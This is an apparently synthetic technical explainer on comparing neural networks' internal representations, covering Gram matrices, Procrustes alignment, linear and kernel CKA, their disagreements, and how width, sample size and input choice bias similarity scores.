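# Does Architecture, Training Data or Task Shape a Neural Network's Internal Geometry? The Evidence from Procrustes Analysis and CKA

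## Hidden-state geometry and what might shape it

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many simple units, and each unit produces one number for a given input. The list of numbers that a layer produces is the network's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so a few hundred inputs give a few hundred points, some close together and others far apart. The pattern of distances and angles among these points is the representational geometry of the inputs.

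Networks that differ in architecture and training often have partly similar geometries, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). Researchers disagree about why. The similarity may come from the networks' architecture, their training data or the task they learned. It may also come from the measurement, since any comparison needs a set of inputs, and a very small or badly chosen set can produce a high score by itself.

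### The representation matrix and the Gram matrix

Klabunde and colleagues describe a network as a chain of functions, one per layer. For n inputs, the hidden states at a layer with d units form the n × d representation matrix R, with one row per input. Here are two invented networks with two units each and three inputs.

| Input | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 |
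|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| car | −3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

Comparing the networks column by column gives conflicting results. Unit 1 of A and unit 1 of B have a correlation of −0.93, while the two second units have a correlation of +0.93. We can instead take the inner product of each pair of rows within a network, multiplying unit by unit and adding the products. For cat and dog, network A gives 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and network B gives (−1)×(−2) + 2×1 = 4. The table of all these inner products is the Gram matrix, G = RRᵀ, and it is the same for both networks.

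| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 4 | −9 |
| dog | 4 | 5 | −9 |
| car | −9 | −9 | 18 |

The Gram matrix determines the distances between inputs. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ, which is 2 for cat and dog and 41 for cat and car. Network B's cloud of points is network A's rotated by 90 degrees. In general, two clouds in spaces of equal dimension have the same Gram matrix exactly when a rotation or reflection maps one onto the other. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) relies on this classical result. The rows and columns of the Gram matrix correspond to inputs rather than units, so it can be used to compare a layer of fifty units with a layer of five thousand.

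The field's two main tools rely on these facts. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that best fits one cloud onto another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) shifts each cloud so that its average is at the origin, then scores the similarity of the two Gram matrices from 0 to 1.

### Why raw coordinates do not line up

The numbering of units in a layer is arbitrary. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that reordering a layer's units, and their outgoing weights to match, produces an equivalent network. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 7 in one network to have the same function as unit 7 in another.

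Rotations raise the same difficulty. Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden states X by a weight matrix W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix A, including one that stretches some directions and squashes others. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give two reasons for not ignoring stretching in a comparison. First, a score that ignores every invertible linear map is the same for all full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, so it is useless for wide layers. Second, stretching affects training, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. By contrast, if the random starting weights favour no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the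 distribution of possible training runs unchanged, so the rotation a particular run ends up with is a matter of chance.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how separate training runs can share a geometry but have incompatible coordinate systems. The front half of one model therefore can't be expected to work with the back half of another.

Codes with equal Gram matrices have the same geometry, but codes with different Gram matrices can be equally good for the same task. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth consider four units that respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions a quarter turn apart. If all four preferences rotate by the same angle φ, a suitably adjusted linear readout still recovers the direction perfectly. Yet the Gram matrix changes, because the inner product between the responses to two stimuli a quarter turn apart is sin φ cos φ, which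 ranges from 0 to one half.

### Brains first, then networks

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, compared responses to the same 92 pictures in two monkeys and four people. The monkey data came from electrodes in 674 cells, the human data from brain scans. Neurons could not be matched one to one, if only because individuals have different numbers of them. Instead, the researchers built a 92-by-92 table for each species, showing how dissimilar the responses to each pair of pictures were, and found that the two tables matched well. In both species, animate objects separated from inanimate ones, and faces and bodies formed their own clusters. Faces of very different-looking animals grouped together, so visual resemblance probably isn't the whole explanation.

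*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) set out the method in general form for brains and computational models. The method drew on earlier work in mathematical psychology by Shepard and Chipman (1970), and Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) later presented it in *Representational geometry* as a framework for relating brain, computation and cognition.

Li and colleagues tested whether separately trained neural networks learn the same features, which they called "convergent learning". They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. The researchers then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose responses correlated with it best. In the first layer, the pairs' correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly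 1, so each network had some features that the other lacked. Groups of units tended to span the same low-dimensional subspaces, but with different axes inside them.

That experiment examined only the effect of chance. Kornblith and colleagues studied random initialization, architecture and dataset separately, so their work is closer to this report's question.

### What can vary

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training dataset. Here it helps to divide the possible influences on geometry slightly differently, into four factors that act before or during training.

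A network's architecture is the kind, number and width of its layers and how they connect. The training data are the examples the network learns from. The training objective is what training is meant to improve, such as classification accuracy or the prediction of the next word. The training procedure is everything else about the training run, including the optimisation method, the number of steps and the seed, a number that determines the random initial weights and often the order of the data.

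The evaluation inputs are separate from all four. Researchers feed them to trained networks to compare the networks, and changing them doesn't change any weights. They are easy to confuse with the training data because the two so often come from the same source. Li and colleagues, for instance, trained on ImageNet and measured on ImageNet's validation images, so "the effect of ImageNet" in their study could mean the effect of the training data or of the evaluation inputs.

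The effects of data and objective are also hard to separate, especially in next-word prediction, where the text supplies both the input and the right answer. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) separated them cleanly using synthetic pictures, each showing a shape with a texture and a colour. Some networks learned to name the shape, some the texture and some the colour, so the task changed while the pool of pictures stayed the same. They tested two architectures and included untrained networks as a baseline. Task had a large effect on how similar the networks' representations were, while architecture had only a small effect.

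### Three meanings of "dataset artifact"

People who doubt that a similarity reflects anything about architecture often call it an artifact of the dataset. The phrase covers three different claims.

One possible explanation is that the training data created the geometry. The geometry would then be a real property of the networks, and two architectures would have similar geometry because their training data contained the same regularities. "Artifact" is an odd word for this, since the measurement isn't wrong.

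**The evaluation inputs created the similarity.** Two photographs that are nearly identical pixel by pixel will probably stay close together in the early layers of any network, whatever its weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of ResNets, a common family of image networks, on 20 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two networks with heavy random noise added to every weight had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95. Cui, Kumar and colleagues then used regression to subtract from each Gram matrix the part that similarities among the raw images could account for. The scores became 0.43 for the randomised pair and 0.72 for the related pair, the order one would expect.

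But the correction can remove too much, because any input structure that a network has learned to keep is also part of its geometry.

Ordinary CKA can give unrelated networks a high score when there are few inputs and many independent units. Under these conditions, the hidden states are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each network's Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and any two such matrices match. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian random points with n inputs and d units, ordinary CKA is about d/(n + d), so 100 inputs and 900 units give about 0.9. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports simulations with 1,024 samples and between 10 and 250,000 random features, in which the uncorrected score depended heavily on the ratio of samples to features. Cui and colleagues used 20 images, so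 this effect may also explain some of the 0.99 they found.

A popular CKA estimator can also return arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when both inputs and units are sparsely sampled, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). A low score from a small sample therefore doesn't prove that the representations differ.

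### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation predicts what happens when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. The table lists these predictions, assuming in each case that only one factor matters.

| Explanation | Change only | If it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture created the geometry | The architecture | The geometry changes; it survives a change of training data |
| Training data created the geometry | The training data | The geometry changes; it survives a change of architecture, and untrained networks lack it |
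| The objective created the geometry | The task, on the same examples | The geometry changes; networks that share a task agree across architectures |
| Evaluation inputs created the similarity | The evaluation inputs, with both networks frozen | The score changes; untrained networks score about as high as trained ones |
| Too few samples created the score | The number of evaluation inputs, drawn from the same source | The score falls as inputs are added; it stays high even when the two networks' inputs are paired at random |

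Random pairing helps tell the last two rows apart. Shuffling the rows of one representation matrix, so that network A's "cat" is paired with network B's "car", should greatly reduce any similarity that came from the inputs themselves, but it barely changes a score that came from having too few samples.

Each of these tests needs a baseline for the similarity between two runs that differ only in their random seed, which is often far from perfect. Hermann and Lampinen, who measured similarity by correlating dissimilarity tables, found 0.624 between two networks trained on shape, 0.408 between two trained on texture, and 0.619 between two untrained networks. A score of 0.4 between different architectures would therefore be well below the baseline for shape but about equal to it for texture.

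Tests of architecture have an additional problem because chance-level scores depend on network width, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows in re-examining the proposal that models converge on a shared representation. Replacing a narrow network with a wide one therefore changes the chance-level score as well as the geometry. Any finding also holds, strictly, only for the sampled inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes this point formally for CKA, where a score from a finite sample describes only the sampled representations unless the sample is rich enough to determine the rest.

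Real results are unlikely to match a single row. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Early layers were similar across the two datasets, but later layers were not, and untrained networks resembled neither set of trained networks. So training mattered, but the choice of dataset mattered mainly in later layers. The comparison does not quite test the effect of data alone, because the labels changed along with the images.

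### Why interpretability depends on the answer

Interpretability research almost always examines the inner workings of one network at a time. Trott asks what would justify extending such a finding to a model nobody has examined. If architecture sets the geometry, a finding should carry over to models with the same architecture but would be doubtful for others. If training data sets it, a finding could carry over to other architectures but might fail for a model trained on different data. If the similarity between networks' geometries comes from the evaluation inputs or a small sample, it doesn't justify extending the finding at all.

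Differences in geometry matter in practice for tools that consist of a direction in hidden-state space, such as one that separates positive from negative reviews. Moving such a direction to another model requires a fitted map between the two spaces, because they differ in dimension and axes (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026). Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used unlabelled prompts to fit linear maps between 11 language models from five families, and transferred tools across all 110 ordered pairs. A sentiment direction transferred with a map fitted on ordinary questions classified 81.7% of reviews correctly, compared with 89.5% for the receiving model's own direction. Adding 256 unlabelled reviews to the map's data raised the transferred direction's accuracy to 89.6%. With a map fitted only on school mathematics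 problems, accuracy was 57.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

A direction that picks out correct answers to science questions behaved similarly. The general map delivered 16% of the improvement that the receiving model's own direction gave, and adding question-and-answer prompts to the data used to fit the map raised this to 88%. That data had already included 600 questions from the same science test, but without candidate answers, whereas the tool is applied to a question together with an answer. For these tools, at least, the inputs used to fit the map mattered more than the models' family or size.

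*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a less hopeful forecast. It reports a CKA between language models of 0.875 in layers before the model's decision and 0.274 in layers after it, and concludes that findings about how models process input should generalise across architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. This conclusion is inferred from similarity scores, not from testing whether tools transfer between models. It is also in slight tension with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, who read the correctness direction three quarters of the way up the network and found that it still transferred.

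Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Researchers have adapted several interpretability techniques to other designs, such as the state-space model Mamba, with varying success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as an open question which parts of the field depend on architecture.

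## How Procrustes alignment and centred kernel alignment work

Procrustes alignment and CKA each turn a pair of representation matrices, X and Y, for the same n inputs into a single number. In a small example with four inputs and two units per network, network X places the inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the corners of a square. Network Y has the same arrangement with its first axis stretched by a factor a, so its points are (a, 0), (−a, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). At a = 1 the two sets of points are identical. As a grows, Y looks increasingly like a line.

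Both methods first centre each matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column. The example is already centred, but this step matters a great deal in real data. Without it, if both clouds sat 100 units from the origin along each of two axes, every entry in both Gram matrices would be near 20,000, and the matrices would look alike however the points were arranged.

### Procrustes alignment

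After centring, the calculation has four steps.

1. Divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both clouds now have the same overall size.
2. Compute the cross-covariance YᵀX, a table with one entry for every pairing of a unit in Y with a unit in X. (The usual factor of 1/n cancels, so it can stay out.)
3. Take the singular value decomposition YᵀX = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ is a diagonal table of non-negative numbers, the singular values.
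4. The best rotation of Y onto X is Q = UVᵀ, and the squared distance that remains is 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values.

The last step follows from expanding the squared distance. For any rotation Q,

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms equal 1 after the rescaling, so only the trace depends on Q. It can be rewritten as tr(Σ · UᵀQV). The matrix UᵀQV is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1, and the trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches that sum when UᵀQV is the identity, which means Q = UVᵀ. No trial-and-error search over rotations is needed.

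In the example, X has norm 2 and Y has norm √(2a² + 2). The cross-covariance before rescaling is diagonal, with entries 2a and 2, so

s = (2a + 2) / (2√(2a² + 2)) = (a + 1) / √(2(a² + 1)).

For a = 2, s is 3/√10, or 0.949, and the squared distance is 0.103. For a = 10, s is 0.774 and the squared distance is 0.452. The axes already line up, so rotation can't reduce the distance, which comes entirely from the stretch.

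Papers report Procrustes results on different scales. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses a dissimilarity that runs from 0 to 2 for normalised matrices, while *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) uses a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Others report the angle arccos s, which *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes as the angle left between two vectors after rotations and reflections are removed. A "Procrustes score of 0.45" could therefore mean a fairly good match on the first scale or a poor one on the second.

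Some researchers prefer R², the share of X's variance that the rotated Y accounts for. When X and Y both have norm 1, a rotation-only fit leaves a residual of 2 − 2s out of a total of 1, so R² = 2s − 1. If the fit may also shrink Y by a factor c, the residual is 1 + c² − 2cs. Its minimum is 1 − s², at c = s, so R² rises to s². The two versions differ by (1 − s)², which is negligible for a close match, but at s = 0.5 R² is 0 without scaling and 0.25 with it.

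The first formula requires equal norms. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) notes that the Procrustes R² has no lower bound. Without the rescaling step, fitting Y onto X in the example with a = 10 leaves a squared residual of 162 against a total sum of squares of 4, so R² is −39.5.

### Linear CKA

Linear CKA uses the same cross-covariance but squares its entries before adding them:

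CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator is the sum of squared covariances between all the units of one network and all the units of the other. The denominator contains the same kind of quantity within each network. It scales the score so that it equals 1 when the two clouds differ only in rotation and overall size. In the example, the numerator is 4a² + 4, and the two norms in the denominator are √8 and √(4a⁴ + 4). CKA is therefore 0.857 for a = 2 and 0.714 for a = 10.

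| Stretch a | s | Squared Procrustes distance | R², rotation only | R², rotation and scale | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.774 | 0.452 | 0.548 | 0.599 | 0.714 |

Neither s nor CKA falls below 0.707, however large a becomes, because Y preserves one of X's two directions even when it is practically a line.

The formula can be written in terms of the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, because the sum of squared covariances between units, ‖YᵀX‖², equals the sum of products of their matching entries. Linear CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. Kornblith and colleagues, who popularised CKA for neural networks, point out that linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians had been using since 1976.

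### The kernel form

The Gram matrix records inner products, but any other suitable similarity function, or kernel, can take their place. Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of inputs in one network and L those in the other, and let H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ be the matrix that centres them. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, is then

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

Statisticians devised HSIC as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. It is not a usable similarity score by itself, because it grows with the size of the clouds. In the example HSIC rises from 2.2 at a = 2 to 44.9 at a = 10, while the match gets worse. CKA corrects for size:

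CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The usual alternative to the inner product is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' hidden states and σ is a bandwidth the researcher sets. The kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they separate. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. With a fraction of 0.4, the kernel is 0.46 for two inputs at half the median distance, 0.04 at the median, and 0.000004 at twice the median. Distant and very distant pairs are practically indistinguishable, so the score depends mostly on local structure, meaning which inputs are close together.

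When σ is large, the kernel is approximately 1 − d²/(2σ²). Centring removes the constant and the terms that depend on only one of the two inputs, leaving a multiple of the ordinary inner product. RBF CKA with a large σ is therefore nearly the same as linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues found that RBF and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear version by default.

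### Why the two scores disagree

Procrustes adds up the singular values of the cross-covariance, and CKA adds up their squares. In the example with a = 10, the singular values are in the ratio 10 to 1, so the stretched direction supplies 91% of the sum and 99% of the sum of squares. CKA therefore gives more weight than Procrustes to the directions with the most variance.

Kornblith and colleagues see that weighting as an advantage, because networks trained from different seeds agree best in their largest principal components, the directions of greatest variance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the shared part of the geometry had far fewer dimensions than the layer had units. In the last layer before the output, it had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. But the same weighting also hides disagreement in directions with less variance.

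CKA can be close to 1 even when two networks share only half their variance. Suppose each network puts half its variance into one direction, along which both arrange the inputs identically, and spreads the other half evenly over 50 directions that have no counterpart in the other network. Then s is 0.5 and the rotation-only R² is 0, but CKA is 0.98.

CKA can also be much lower than s, so neither measure is simply a stricter version of the other. If 90% of each network's variance is spread evenly over a thousand shared directions, and the remaining 10% lies in one direction that the other network lacks, s is 0.9 and CKA is 0.07.

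Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, worked out the limits of this disagreement. If the Gram matrices have ranks p and q, meaning that the centred clouds occupy p and q dimensions, then

CKA / √(pq) ≤ s² ≤ min(p, q) · CKA.

For clouds with hundreds of dimensions, these bounds rule out very little. Replacing each rank with the effective dimension tightens the lower bound. The effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of a Gram matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with 50 unshared directions, the effective dimension is 3.9, and the lower bound becomes 0.98/3.9 = 0.25, which is exactly s².

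The same paper shows that s can be computed from the Gram matrices alone, without finding a rotation. The Procrustes distance is then the Bures distance between the Gram matrices, which physicists use to compare quantum states. Procrustes and CKA therefore use the same information about the networks and differ only in how they compare the two Gram matrices. Applying CKA to the square roots of the Gram matrices undoes most of the extra weight it gives to large directions. The resulting score never exceeds s and stays fairly close to it, and for the stretched square the two are equal.

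Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, relate linear CKA to linear readouts, which predict some property of the input from a weighted sum of a layer's units. Suppose each input is assigned a random target number, and the best readout is fitted to each network with a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA is exactly the agreement between the two sets of predictions, averaged over all such random targets and normalised. The targets that matter in practice, such as whether a review is positive, aren't random, so a high CKA doesn't guarantee agreement on any one of them.

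They also prove that if the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised clouds is small, the average difference between readouts is small too. The converse holds only if the difference between the Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. The first result limits the raw difference between predictions, so it doesn't rule out the case above with s at 0.9 and CKA at 0.07, where CKA's denominator is tiny. Such cases may be rare in real networks. According to Harvey and colleagues, high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA in practical settings in the experiments in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*.

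### Paired inputs and unequal widths

Row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same input, or from two inputs that the researcher has deliberately matched. If we take two identical copies of the square and swap the second and third rows of one, both clouds still contain the same points, but s and CKA fall to 0.5. Mismatched rows can therefore score above 0, which is one reason to compare any score with a null baseline from randomly paired inputs.

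Pairing is easy when two models read the same sentences, but harder when one model reads legal text and then medical text, because no legal sentence naturally corresponds to a given medical one. Researchers must then choose the pairs before using either measure, and the score depends partly on their choice.

Unlike CKA, Procrustes as originally defined needs layers of equal width. One common remedy is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which places its points in the larger space without changing the distances between them. Another is to reduce both matrices to the same number of principal components, which discards some variance. Harvey and colleagues show that neither step is necessary, because the singular values of a rectangular cross-covariance give the same result as padding with zeros.

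Width still limits the score. If the narrower cloud has 50 dimensions, and the 50 directions in which the wider one varies most account for 81% of its variance, s cannot exceed √0.81 = 0.9. So a narrow layer can score below 1 against a wide one even if it reproduces the wide layer's main structure as well as its width allows.

### What each measure ignores

Three other measures appear often in the same literature. Linear regression predicts X from Y with the best-fitting linear map and reports R². A rotation with a change of scale is one such map, so on the same inputs R² is always at least s². R² also depends on which representation is predicted from which. Predicting the first column of the square from both columns gives an R² of 1, but predicting both columns from the first gives 0.5. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*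 handles this by fitting maps in both directions. If Y has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, regression fits perfectly whatever X contains, so the fit has to be tested on held-out inputs.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each network such that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair of directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Its score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Equivalently, one can rescale every direction in each cloud to equal variance and then apply Procrustes or CKA. If the two networks have equal widths, Procrustes then gives the mean correlation and CKA the mean squared correlation. Because of the rescaling, a direction with almost no variance counts as much as the one with the most.

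Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a simpler measure that compares each input's k nearest neighbours in network X with its k nearest in network Y. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all inputs. With random pairing, the expected score is k/(n − 1). Only the ranking of distances matters, so the score can stay constant while the geometry changes. In the stretched square with k = 2, the overlap is 1 until a reaches √3. Beyond that, the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) become each other's nearest neighbours, and the overlap drops to 0.75, where it stays as a increases from 2 to 10.

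The table shows which changes to a network's hidden states leave each score the same.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance without rescaling | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| Procrustes distance with unit norms | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| RBF CKA | Ignored | Ignored if σ is a fraction of the median distance | Counts |
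| Canonical correlation | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Linear regression, X from Y | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored for Y, counts for X |
| Neighbour overlap (Euclidean distance) | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

For the stretched square, canonical correlation and regression both give 1 at every value of a. That score is reasonable if the question is what a later layer could extract with a linear map, since the stretch hardly matters there, but a measure of distances and angles should register the stretch. *Contravariance Theory* argues that the choice of measure matters less for minimal networks trained on hard tasks, where agreement up to a linear map in adjacent layers forces individual units to agree too.

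### The layer-matching test of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues needed a way to choose among these measures without knowing how similar two networks are. They assumed only that in two networks with the same architecture but different seeds, layer 5 of one should resemble layer 5 of the other more than it resembles layer 4 or layer 6. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For every layer in each copy, they found the most similar layer in each of the other copies and counted how often the two were in the same position. Guessing would succeed roughly one time in ten.

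| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Linear HSIC and linear CKA differ only in the denominator, which corrects for size, so this correction accounts for the whole rise from 22.2% to 99.3%. The weaker result at σ = 0.2 suggests that a kernel can be too local, since at that bandwidth two inputs at the median distance have a kernel value of only about 0.000004. Two refinements of canonical correlation, which drop or down-weight its minor directions, reached at most 15.1%.

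These results made linear CKA the default measure for several years, but they do not fully justify that status. In the same paper, every measure beat chance on transformers, whose layers all have the same width, and mean squared canonical correlation was among the best. The comparison did not include Procrustes. The test also checks only whether a measure ranks layers correctly within a pair of networks, so it does not show that a CKA of 0.8 for one pair means the same as 0.8 for another pair with different widths or evaluation inputs.

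Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to diagnose problems in networks. When they made a plain convolutional network eight times deeper, they found that more than half its layers had nearly the same geometry as the last layer. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer, accuracy likewise stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, did not show this plateau.

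In another experiment, they varied the number of channels per layer. Wider networks were more similar to one another, with CKA approaching 1, and similarity levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. CKA's upward bias in wide layers also raises these scores, but it may explain only a little of the increase because real units are far from independent.

### From scores to distances

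Many methods for clustering a large set of networks, or for predicting some property of a network from its position among the others, assume the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) sets out a family of measures that satisfy it.

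Their method first transforms each representation matrix in a fixed way, for instance by centring it. It then finds the smallest distance, or the smallest angle, that any alignment in a chosen set can achieve. The result is a true distance if the alignments preserve lengths and form a group, meaning that combining any two or undoing any one gives another alignment in the set. If the only alignments allowed are reorderings of units, the measure matches the units of the two networks one to one. If all rotations and reflections are allowed, it is the Procrustes distance. Rescaling all directions to equal variance before rotating gives a measure related to canonical correlation, and partial rescaling gives measures between that and Procrustes.

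The quantity 1 − s isn't a true distance because it can violate the triangle inequality. It is half the squared Procrustes distance, and squared distances can violate the inequality even for three points on a line. For points at positions 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1. Both arccos s and the square root of 2 − 2s are true distances. Similarly, 1 − CKA can violate the inequality, so the angle arccos CKA should be used when a true distance is needed.

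Williams and colleagues counted how often 1 − s violates the inequality. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of 1,128 pairs violated it. In one layer of NAS-Bench-101, a large public collection of image-classification architectures, about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs did. The violations also affected clustering, and the tree of brain regions built with 1 − s differed noticeably from the one built with the angle.

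The more freedom an alignment has, the more inputs it needs. In tests on convolutional networks, measures that allowed any linear map converged more slowly than those that allowed only rotations or reorderings. Treating every position in an image as a separate unit also slowed convergence. With this approach, the Procrustes distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set, whereas a version that rotated only the channels approached its final value much sooner.

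The researchers then used the distances to place 2,000 of the NAS-Bench-101 networks in a common space, separately for each of five layers. Networks that were close together at one layer tended to be close at the others. A network's position also predicted its test accuracy moderately well, even at the first layer. That layer has the same design in every network, so the differences must have arisen during training, through gradients passed back from later layers with different designs.

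## When a similarity score misleads

A similarity score can be high for two networks with nothing in common, or low for two that do the same job in nearly the same way. The causes include small samples and the way networks encode information in their units, and fixing one cause usually doesn't fix the others.

### Chance scores rise with width

Pairing the inputs at random shows how high a score can be by chance. For linear CKA, the average over all possible pairings has an exact formula, which *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) gives for the equivalent RV coefficient:

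average CKA under random pairing = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs, and PR_A and PR_B are the effective dimensions of the two clouds.

The average CKA over random shuffles is above zero because of how the entries of the centred Gram matrices line up. The diagonal entries are the inputs' inner products with themselves, so they are positive. Each row adds up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries are negative on average. Shuffling the inputs keeps diagonal entries on the diagonal, so diagonal entries always multiply diagonal entries and off-diagonal entries multiply off-diagonal ones. Both kinds of product are positive on average. In the four-point square used earlier, the effective dimension is 2 and the formula gives 2/3. Of the 24 ways to pair the square with itself, 8 are symmetries with a CKA of 1 and the other 16 give 0.5, so the average is 2/3, as the formula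 predicts.

For isotropic Gaussian data, which vary equally in every direction, a sample of n inputs with d units has an effective dimension of about nd/(n + d). The chance scores for 1,024 inputs are as follows.

| Units in each network | Effective dimension of the sample | Average CKA | Average neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 114 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
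| 4,096 | 819 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real networks are less extreme. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) notes that hidden states usually have a far lower effective dimension than their number of units. Two layers of 4,096 units with an effective dimension of 50 would have a CKA of only 0.05 by chance. But effective dimension varies between models and layers, so each comparison needs its own baseline.

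Width also inflates the score when the networks do have something in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić analyse two Gaussian clouds that share part of their variance. If they share half of it, CKA with unlimited data is 0.25. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.33 for 128 units and 0.85 for 4,096 units. They prove that for any fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider, whatever the true value.

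In simulations with unrelated data, chance scores differ between similarity measures. Procrustes similarity depends on width. The mean canonical correlation peaks when the number of units is close to the number of inputs, then falls. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the two networks' dissimilarity tables, stays near zero.

Using more inputs reduces the problem. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on subsets of ImageNet containing 1 to 40 images from each of 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA became stable at 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total, but the version with the narrowest kernel needed more. A stable score can still be biased. For isotropic data with 4,096 units, the chance CKA would still be 0.29 with 10,000 inputs.

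### Choosing the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of 768 scores will be above the average, and deeper models have more pairs that could produce a high score.

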